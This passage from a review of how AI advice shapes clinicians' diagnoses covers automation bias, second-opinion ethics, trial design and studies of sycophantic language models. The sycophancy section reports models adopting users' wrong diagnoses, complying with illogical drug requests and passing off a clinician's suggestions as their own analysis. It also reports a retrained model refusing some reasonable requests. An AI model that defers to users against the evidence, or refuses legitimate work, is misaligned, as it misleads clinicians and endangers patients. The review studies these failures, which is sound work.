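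The overlap in errors also matters to the ethicists' dispute over whether a doctor may act on a diagnosis because an AI has confirmed it. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a doctor may, starting from how second opinions work between human doctors. When two equally competent doctors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, both should become less confident, and they can resolve the disagreement by exchanging reasons. An AI cannot exchange reasons. Some software shows which features most influenced its output, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor still has to interpret them, which is different from hearing a colleague's reasons.

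They compare an AI diagnosis that conflicts with the doctor's to one from a colleague who dies before anyone can discuss it. However good the colleague's record, the doctor in charge could not responsibly just adopt that diagnosis. Their "rule of disagreement" therefore requires another doctor's opinion, but only when the AI contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel's defence of acting on agreement is more about responsibility than accuracy. They argue that when the AI agrees with the doctor, the doctor has no reason to suspect an error, even if there is one. But a doctor who knows that the AI shares some of their blind spots does have a reason.

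The table shows that with independent errors, the rule would send 29 patients in 100 to another doctor and miss 3 shared errors. With shared blind spots, it would send only 15 and miss 10. A hospital could easily take the smaller number of conflicts as a sign that everything was going well.

The rule also depends on the doctor diagnosing first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that doctors might let the AI diagnose first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest preventing this through professional ethics or with software that only responds to a diagnosis the doctor has already made. Without such a safeguard, the doctor and the AI might agree only because the doctor copied the AI.

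Jongsma and Sand (2022) point out in their reply, *Agree to disagree*, that two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. The doctors can find out which by talking, but a doctor can't do this with an AI whose workings are opaque. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that if a conflict with the AI requires another doctor's opinion, so does agreement.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe this in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* as a call for a second human opinion in every case, but Jongsma and Sand are more hesitant. They point out that checking every case would make diagnosis slower than it was before AI, which may be a reason to reject Kempt and Nagel's rule altogether. They mention other remedies, including making AI systems easier to understand and training doctors to notice when a system becomes less accurate.

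Checking every agreed diagnosis would be expensive. In the example with independent errors, doctors would have to review 71 agreed cases to look for 3 mistakes. With shared blind spots, they would review 85 to look for 10, and the second doctor might share the first doctor's blind spots. Ploug (2022) suggests in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that another independent AI system could sometimes provide the second opinion. That would probably be cheaper, but two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

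Simulations by Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that false confirmation is likely to be pervasive, though the result of any such simulation depends heavily on the assumed overlap in errors. As a middle course, they recommend that doctors decide before consulting the AI, receive prompts about the risk of false confirmation and question the AI's explanations. In his thesis, Rosenbacke adds that how AI second opinions are managed should depend on the risk to the patient and the AI's accuracy.

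This is more practical than checking every agreement or none, but knowing the AI's accuracy isn't enough. The AI in the example is 85% accurate in both columns, yet the number of shared errors more than triples. To decide where to concentrate its checks, a hospital would need to know how often the AI is wrong when its own doctors are wrong. In the version with 30 hard cases, all 10 shared errors are among 15 agreed diagnoses, so a second doctor could review those 15 instead of all 85, if someone could recognise the hard cases beforehand.

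In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) question whether doctors need to resolve every disagreement with an AI. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Asking another doctor could cause a dangerous delay and might only produce a third plan. The doctor could instead take the AI's recommendation into account and choose a short course of treatment.

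Pozzi and colleagues also reject the assumption that agreement is unproblematic, because both parties can be wrong. They argue that a doctor and an AI count as independent sources if they track different indicators, as when the AI analyses a scan and the doctor examines the patient. Tracking different indicators probably makes them less likely to share errors, but it can't guarantee independence, since an unusual disease might produce both a misleading scan and misleading symptoms. Their argument is also in tension with Jongsma and Sand's earlier worry about people who agree for different reasons, because agreement should normally count for more if those reasons come from separate evidence.

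Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can cover every kind of disagreement. This seems right for treatment decisions like the one in their example, where the doctor's choice and the AI's recommendation are each meant to prevent a different harm. It is less helpful to a hospital deciding which diagnoses to check among the many on which doctor and AI agree.

### Better judgment or more distrust?

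Training can easily make clinicians follow wrong advice less often by making them distrust all advice. To see why that isn't enough, suppose the AI conflicts with the clinician's first judgment in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. There are again only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who rejects wrong advice makes the right diagnosis.

| | Share of right advice followed | Share of wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
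|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 56 + 12 = 68 |
| After training that creates general distrust | 60% | 40% | 42 + 18 = 60 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 80% | 40% | 56 + 18 = 74 |

Training clinicians to distrust AI advice in general and training them to tell right advice from wrong both reduce the share of wrong advice they follow from 60% to 40%. A trial that measured only this share would show no difference between the two, although general distrust causes 8 errors and better discrimination prevents 6. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice followed is more informative. It is 20 percentage points before training, stays at 20 with general distrust and widens to 40 with better discrimination.

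Clinicians can also trust all advice too little, so telling correct advice from incorrect advice is not the only thing that matters. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study seldom let correct advice change a wrong diagnosis, and they might have made fewer errors if they had trusted the AI more. A warning about AI mistakes could have led them to make more.

Most published measures of reliance capture only part of this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Eight measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, which includes answers they would have reached without it. Seven measured how clinicians' decisions changed after the advice, by counting switches or calculating the weight of advice. Researchers can judge the AI's influence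 better from these changes, but they can't tell whether it was good unless they separate right advice from wrong.

Two studies measured agreement with wrong advice and called it overreliance or automation bias. This is a useful measure of harm, but a clinician who ignores the AI may get an excellent score. Final accuracy, the most common measure of performance, includes both the benefits and the harms of advice but doesn't separate them. If accuracy stays the same after training, clinicians may have ignored the lesson, or they may have rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, by the same amount.

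The review recommends "appropriate trust", which means relying on the AI to the extent that it is likely to improve on one's own judgment. Experts as a group come fairly close to this, since they generally trust AI less and often have less to gain from it. But the review found that clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, so a clinician can have about the right amount of trust on average and still follow wrong advice. The review suggests measuring attitudes, actions and performance together, which only 5 of the 45 studies did.

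### What a training trial needs

A trial of training should randomly assign clinicians to a trained or an untrained group. Without the untrained group, researchers could mistake the effect of practising the task for an effect of the lesson. Ideally, the untrained group would take an unrelated lesson of the same length, because attending any course could make people more careful for a while.

Both groups need to see right and wrong advice, and researchers need to record each clinician's first judgment before the advice appears. They can then distinguish clinicians who were persuaded by the advice from those who already agreed with it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar recommendation for radiologists' everyday work. Recording a judgment first may itself make clinicians more careful, so both groups in a trial must do it.

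Testing clinicians only on cases where the AI disagrees with them is not enough, because a course could teach them to handle conflicting advice perfectly without helping them catch errors that the AI confirms. Researchers also need to record how often clinicians correct wrong diagnoses that the AI agreed with, and how often they abandon correct ones that it agreed with. Confidence ratings and requests for further tests would show whether training made clinicians more cautious without changing their diagnoses.

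Falsely confirmed cases may be rare. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong about the same 3% of patients, a participant who reads 50 cases will encounter only one or two. Researchers could script the AI to agree with wrong first judgments, much as Röthlingshöfer and colleagues scripted their symptom checker, but this would increase the proportion of wrong advice.

That proportion can determine whether training appears to work. Suppose researchers add AI errors to the test, so that the AI is right in only 40 of 100 conflicts. Before training, clinicians who follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice would make 56 correct decisions. General distrust would raise this to 60, even though the same distrust lowered it from 68 to 60 when the AI was right in 70 conflicts. A trial therefore needs at least one test with a realistic error rate, and enough participants and cases to produce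 a useful number of false confirmations. A separate test could contain extra errors, as long as researchers don't use its overall accuracy to predict clinical performance.

Finally, researchers should test both groups again after a delay, using new cases and no reminder of the lesson. People adjust their trust as they gain experience with a system, yet only one of the 45 studies in the review followed clinicians' use of AI over time. An immediate test can show that clinicians understood a warning and applied it while it was fresh, but not whether they still apply it after weeks of working with a system that is usually right.

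## How a user's expectation shapes what a language model answers

A language model works from whatever the user types, so a doctor who types a suspected diagnosis includes it with the facts of the case. The suspicion can lead the model to agree, and that agreement then seems to confirm it. Software that reads mammograms gives the same output whatever the radiologist suspects, because the suspicion is not part of its input.

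### From a suspicion to a supporting answer

In an invented case, a 70-year-old man has had a headache for three weeks. His neck is stiff after long days at a computer, his scalp is tender and his jaw aches when he chews. The stiff neck suggests a tension headache, which is harmless. The scalp and jaw symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness.

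In a neutral version, the doctor lists all of these findings and asks, "What could explain this?" A doctor who already suspects a tension headache might type, "I think my patient has a tension headache. He's had it for three weeks and his neck is stiff from computer work. Does that fit?"

The leading version of the doctor's question names a diagnosis and omits the two findings that count against it. This framing influences the model's answer, which will probably support the diagnosis with a fluent list of reasons. The doctor then treats the answer as an independent second opinion, although much of it restates the doctor's own.

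People may not notice that their questions are leading. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe research on web searches in which people often used narrow terms, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", without recognising the bias. A search engine can only select from existing pages, whereas a language model writes new text to suit the query. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) reports that leading questions about treatments are common in real health conversations with chatbots.

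### Sycophancy and selective information

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* suggests that treating the user as right is an easy way for a model to appear helpful.

The reply in the headache case isn't necessarily sycophantic. Without the scalp and jaw symptoms, tension headache is a reasonable answer, though it would be better for the model to ask about other symptoms. The model would be sycophantic if the doctor listed every finding and it still put tension headache first because the doctor had named it. Researchers can test for this by keeping the findings the same and changing only the stated opinion. But even a model that isn't sycophantic could mislead a doctor who left out the aching jaw.

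It is sometimes reasonable for a model to change its position in response to the user, as *SWAY* (2026), a study of six models, acknowledges. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may have noticed things they didn't tell the model. But if the model gives weight to the doctor's opinion, the doctor would be counting the same evidence twice by treating its agreement as a new reason for that opinion.

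Batista and Griffiths worked out mathematically what happens to people who make this mistake. They compared two sources of evidence:

unbiased source: evidence ~ p(evidence | truth)

sycophantic source: evidence ~ p(evidence | user's hypothesis)

The first source supplies examples in proportion to how often they occur, while the second supplies examples that would be typical if the user were right. Suppose 100 doctors see the same patient, and each thinks pneumonia is 60% likely and heart failure 40% likely. Sixty of them ask about pneumonia and 40 about heart failure, and each keeps receiving evidence typical of the diagnosis they named. Eventually 60 are almost certain of pneumonia and 40 of heart failure. Their average belief in pneumonia is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing, but each doctor is much more confident. This can happen even if none of them has confirmation bias, as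 long as they are mistaken about where the evidence came from.

### How much wording changes medical answers

Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto measured how much misleading wording can reduce a model's accuracy in radiology. They tested ten models on 400 questions in the style of specialist exams, half of them with images (RSNA, *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, 2026). Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, and they asked it once plainly and once with each of three misleading cues.

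| Cue in the question | Accuracy, text questions | Accuracy, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

On image questions, the models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing with each cue, so the cues must have steered them towards wrong answers and not merely made their answers more random. The researchers suggest that misleading language may override what the model extracts from the image.

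They also tried two remedies, neither of which restored the original accuracy. Instructing the model to identify and disregard misleading cues raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. Showing it an example of a cue that led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions. Even the 24.9-point gain was little more than half of the drop that the expert-like statement had caused on image questions.

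The cues in this experiment were always misleading, whereas a radiologist's suspicions are often right. The results therefore show how much damage a wrong suspicion can do, but not whether radiologists would lose accuracy overall by stating their suspicions.

Models can also go along with a false premise when they have the information to reject it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to do things such as explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand name for the same drug. These models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 illogical requests. Llama 3 70B refused the most, and it refused only 21.

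When researchers told GPT-4 and GPT-4o that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts, the models refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained why. After extra training, GPT-4o-mini refused every illogical request in a new set about cancer drugs, but complied with only 15 of 20 logical requests. A remedy that helps a model resist illogical requests can also make it reject reasonable ones, and remedies for clinicians carry a similar risk.

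Newer models tend to do better, though they still sometimes adopt a user's wrong answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient kept insisting on a diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The average was 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one. In those conversations, the rate was only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of two popular chatbots.

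When the simulated patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. A neutral follow-up question caused fewer changes in most of the models. A doctor who tests an answer by expressing doubt may therefore learn little from the reply, because the model may change a correct diagnosis too.

Doctors often give a model their reasoning as well as a diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, presented 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, first without and then with a clinician's possible diagnoses and proposed next steps. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had without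 the clinician's input. They listed it 5.4 points less often when the clinician had missed it, and for GPT-4o the drop was 29.8 points.

The average gain from sharing one's reasoning is larger than the average loss, but part of the gain probably comes from the model copying the doctor's list, and a doctor who has already listed the right diagnosis benefits less from seeing it repeated. Doctors who have missed the diagnosis need the model's help most, and sharing the list made the model less helpful to them. Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering", in which a model takes up the clinician's suggestions and presents them as its own analysis. It can be harder to notice than open agreement.

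The researchers also tested how models responded when a clinician argued for a different diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97.0% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering abandoned right diagnoses in at most 7.3% of cases, but they corrected wrong ones in only 26.3% to 27.5%.

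### Asking differently

A user can reduce sycophancy by turning a statement into a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) used 440 variations of prompts and found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially statements that sounded certain or were written in the first person. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports a 24% reduction in agreement bias when statements became questions. Dubois and colleagues also found that asking a question worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In the experiments for *SWAY*, such an instruction sometimes made sycophancy worse.

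Questions can contain assumptions too. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts asking what happens if you eat watermelon seeds with asking why eating them is harmful, which assumes that it is. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) cites research in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time. In the headache case, "Could this be a tension headache?" is probably better than "This is a tension headache", but "What could explain this?" doesn't favour any diagnosis.

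Doctors can also withhold their hypothesis until the model has answered, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily to their users. But an open question that omits the aching jaw would still make giant cell arteritis harder for the model to identify. Entering the full notes would help only if the doctor had asked the patient about the jaw.

Doctors who share their reasoning can say they are unsure of it. Lopez and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". GPT-5's list of possible diagnoses had included the correct one in 75.5% of simulations without a clinician's input and 65.1% after misleading reasoning. The added statement closed this gap while preserving the benefit of good reasoning. But it did little to move the correct diagnosis to the top of the list, which matters if a hurried doctor reads only the first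 suggestion. It also did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

These experiments didn't isolate how asking for evidence against a hypothesis affects a clinical answer, though asking for it seems sensible. Dietrich's instruction to look for misleading cues is close to such a request, and it only partly restored accuracy. Batista and Griffiths tested something similar in an experiment that also measured what people concluded.

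### What people conclude and decide

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 adults to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants stated a guess, received another sequence from a chatbot and guessed again. Of those using the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even-number sequences regardless of their guesses. When the researchers told the chatbot to choose sequences that contradicted the participant's guess, 14.1% found it.

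Contrary examples were therefore more helpful than the ordinary chatbot, but independent examples appeared to help even more. This is some reason to withhold a hypothesis from the model instead of stating it and asking for a challenge. However, the participants didn't choose either approach, and a number game is very different from diagnosing a patient.

In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, several clinicians who had used AMIE, a medical language model, said that their follow-up questions could lead it to inaccurate conclusions. They recognised that the evidence didn't support these conclusions, but interviews can't be used to identify cases that nobody noticed.

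Patients may find a chatbot's answers harder to judge. Manoranjan and colleagues describe a man with leukaemia whose chatbot reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, even after two other doctors contradicted the chatbot, and by the time he relented it was too late. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

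*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, provides the best evidence on clinicians' final decisions. Seventy physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, and nearly all said the AI had increased their confidence. One group pasted in their own answers along with the case, while the other saw the AI's analysis before answering. The AI was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

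The physicians who answered first still improved after consulting the AI, with their average score rising from 75% to 82%. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, not a statistically significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, that group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physicians who answered first, which was statistically significant.

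We would expect this if pasting in an answer made the AI less useful, but the order could also have affected the physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first may have been more willing to adopt it, which would usually have helped because the AI alone scored at least as well as they did. Other researchers have measured physicians' decisions after planting errors in a language model's answers, but those errors didn't depend on what the physicians typed.

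A trial could separate these explanations by having all the physicians answer first, then randomly giving them AI advice generated with or without their answers. Researchers would need a separate trial to test whether teaching physicians to ask neutral questions improves their diagnoses.

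## How wrong AI advice changes clinical decisions

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians miss disease they would have found alone. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured this effect among ten mammogram readers in the NHS Breast Screening Programme, and tracked their eyes to see whether the advice also changed how they searched.

### When the software misses a cancer

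The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose a set of mammograms on which the system was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14, marked healthy tissue in 14 from women without cancer, and was right on the other 32.

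| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median share that readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women with false marks: median share that readers cleared | 21% | 39% |
| Cancers the AI missed: fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Healthy women with false marks: length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Of the 14 cancers in the first row, the typical reader found 10 without the AI and only 5 or 6 with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links the shorter gaze fixations to the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' own abstract links those fixations to the false marks.

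When the software fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist has no mark to question. This is dangerous because, if the missing mark leads the radiologist to search less, they may not see the tumour and so have no reason to disagree with the software. If the software marks something that isn't a tumour, the radiologist can inspect that spot and dismiss the mark.

The gaze data support this explanation only weakly. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms without marks. Over that time, the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain losing almost half the cancers. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

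*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd, because the readers didn't know when it was wrong. If readers search for less time when the AI leaves no mark, they should do so for healthy women too. But the test included only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

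The readers also cleared more healthy women when the AI had falsely marked their mammograms, so they weren't simply following the marks. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did with the AI, which had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them.

Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call women back for further tests on the second reading. That alone would make them find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the cases again. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped.

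Taib and colleagues advise developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read. These aims conflict if a developer reduces missed cancers by lowering the score needed for a mark, since that would also produce more marks.

### When the software gives a wrong answer

An earlier experiment tested advice that was harder to overlook. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the researchers showed a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The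 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 20. The comparison is also weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

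*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which radiology residents were given a language model's estimates of cancer risk. The residents chose the right next step in 126 of 150 readings (84.0%) when the estimate was right, and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) when it was deliberately wrong. A wrong risk estimate may do less harm than a wrong suggested category, because residents can copy a category but still have to turn an estimate into a decision.

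In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) analysed 28 experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells, which were also used to test for confirmation bias. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. They found false conflict errors in 38 of 560 cases, where an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right answer by following the AI.

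By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet it also reduced the average error in the experts' estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the 25% threshold. For example, if the true figure is 24%, an expert who moves from 10% to 26% is much closer to it but is now above the threshold.

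Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 errors as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical research. But they divided by all 560 cases, including those that could not produce this error because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate among the remaining cases must be higher. On the other hand, some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second reading even without the AI.

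Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, with 19 in 280 cases both with and without a countdown. It appeared to make them larger, with final estimates off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically, and it could easily be chance, since each group had only 19 errors and the standard error of the difference was about 6 points.

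### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors once they no longer see its advice. The participants were psychology students and online volunteers, not clinicians. They decided whether images of dark and light cells showed an invented disease, using a simple rule about which colour was more common. A fictitious AI was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

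In the second experiment, participants with the AI misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the participants who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. The former AI users also tended to extend the error to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer.

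In the third experiment, starting without the AI did not protect participants from its mistakes. Those who started alone misclassified 7% of the critical images, but this rose to 37% once the AI began advising them. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% with its advice and 33% after it was removed. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough protection either, since about 81% of participants said they had detected some.

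Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have either needed time to resume careful checking or learned a new rule from the AI. Errors barely declined in the third experiment, which supports the second explanation. Participants had some reason to learn from the AI, since nobody told them which answers were right and the AI's answers matched the original rule on most images. Clinicians have more knowledge to help them spot a system's errors, but they too may get little feedback. The experiments tested people only minutes after the AI was removed, so they can't show how long a clinician would keep such a habit.

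This is a particular worry for trainees, who may use AI from the time they start learning to read scans. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for special care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

### When advice corrects the clinician

The same willingness to change one's mind can help when the advice is good. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions, and after each one they received advice from the language model GPT-4 and could revise their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

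The physicians had the most room to improve on the question of where to send the patient. Only 12% initially chose the right answer, aspirin and immediate referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. The trial included no wrong advice and no group that reconsidered without AI. Goh and colleagues found that later versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. If the physicians had received that answer, it would have confirmed their most common mistake.

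Emergency physicians also responded to correct advice in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, which used chest X-rays showing air around a lung. After an AI alert, they ordered a CT scan in about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had initially missed. Every alert was correct, so the experiment can't show whether false alerts would have led them to order unnecessary scans.

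In mammography, AI may both help and mislead radiologists by changing where they look. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured them and helped them move quickly through normal cases. This shift in attention saves effort when the AI is right, but it leaves less attention for a cancer in an area that the AI hasn't marked.

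AI doesn't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists took longer to read the images when software marked them.

Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends heavily on how many cancers the AI misses. Suppose that using AI lowers the share of these missed cancers that readers find by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI misses 10 cancers in every 100, readers find about 3 fewer of those 10. They can make up for this by finding about 4 percentage points more of the other 90. If the AI misses 30, readers find almost 10 fewer and need a gain of about 14 points on the other 70.

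*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a prospective study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts this result with the eye-tracking study. He argues that hospitals should evaluate the clinician and the AI together, because accuracy figures for the AI alone don't measure its effect on the clinician. The two studies are compatible because the prospective study measured overall detection, while the eye-tracking study concentrated on cases where the AI failed.

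### What experience protects against

Experience makes clinicians less likely to adopt a wrong answer, but it doesn't fully protect them. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Their resistance didn't seem to reduce their accuracy when the suggestion was right, since they then did about as well as the less experienced radiologists. In the simulation with risk estimates, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of residents early in their training but not that of advanced residents.

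In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the pathology experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone. But higher confidence while using the AI went with greater reliance on it. A clinician who feels sure after seeing the AI's advice may therefore be relying on it more than one who felt sure beforehand.

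Experts who rely less on AI advice don't necessarily judge it better. Of the ten studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that examined how experts used advice, five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship between expertise and reliance. On performance, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

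The same review found that clinicians' attitudes predicted more consistently whether they would accept advice. Those who trusted AI more beforehand generally accepted more of its advice, but none of the studies tested whether this trust improved or harmed their performance. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust and confidence in some experiments, so they may sense a problem without being able to identify the error.

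Years in the job are also an imperfect measure of skill at a particular task. In the prospective mammography study, the general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the breast specialists 11, yet the general radiologists performed worse. In the melanoma data that Rosenbacke reanalysed, the most experienced clinicians were more prone than others to switch to wrong advice.

Experience probably protects clinicians least when the AI fails to mark an abnormality. An expert can compare a suggested diagnosis with similar cases from memory, but a missing mark doesn't prompt any comparison. The readers in the eye-tracking study had long experience of mammograms, but when the AI left cancers unmarked, they still missed almost half of those they could find alone. However, they had little experience with the AI, and the study had no group of novices, so it can't show whether experience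 reduced the number of missed cancers.

### How the two biases combine

Suppose two hospitals each have 100 cases in which the AI is wrong, and the clinician's final diagnosis matches the AI's in 40 of them. At the first hospital, the clinician had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's output in 35 of those 40 cases, and switched from a correct diagnosis in the other 5. At the second, the numbers are reversed. Clinicians at the first hospital need to recheck cases when the AI agrees with them, while those at the second need to stop abandoning correct diagnoses. Researchers can't distinguish the two hospitals unless they record clinicians' diagnoses before showing them the AI's output.

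AuntMinnieEurope reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%). The rates are similar, but the 36% may include mistakes the radiologists would have made without the advice.

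In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents explained why they had changed a BI-RADS category after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only a resident's confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The advice can therefore reassure a resident without prompting another look at the image.

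Automation bias and confirmation bias can also affect the same reading. A radiologist who expects the software to catch any cancer may skim a mammogram and judge it normal, which is automation bias. When the software marks nothing, the radiologist may take this as confirmation and move on without looking again, which is confirmation bias. The error grid would record only a false confirmation. To detect the automation bias, researchers would need to compare this radiologist's first judgments with those of radiologists who don't expect help from AI.

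## Courses, warnings and instruction about bias
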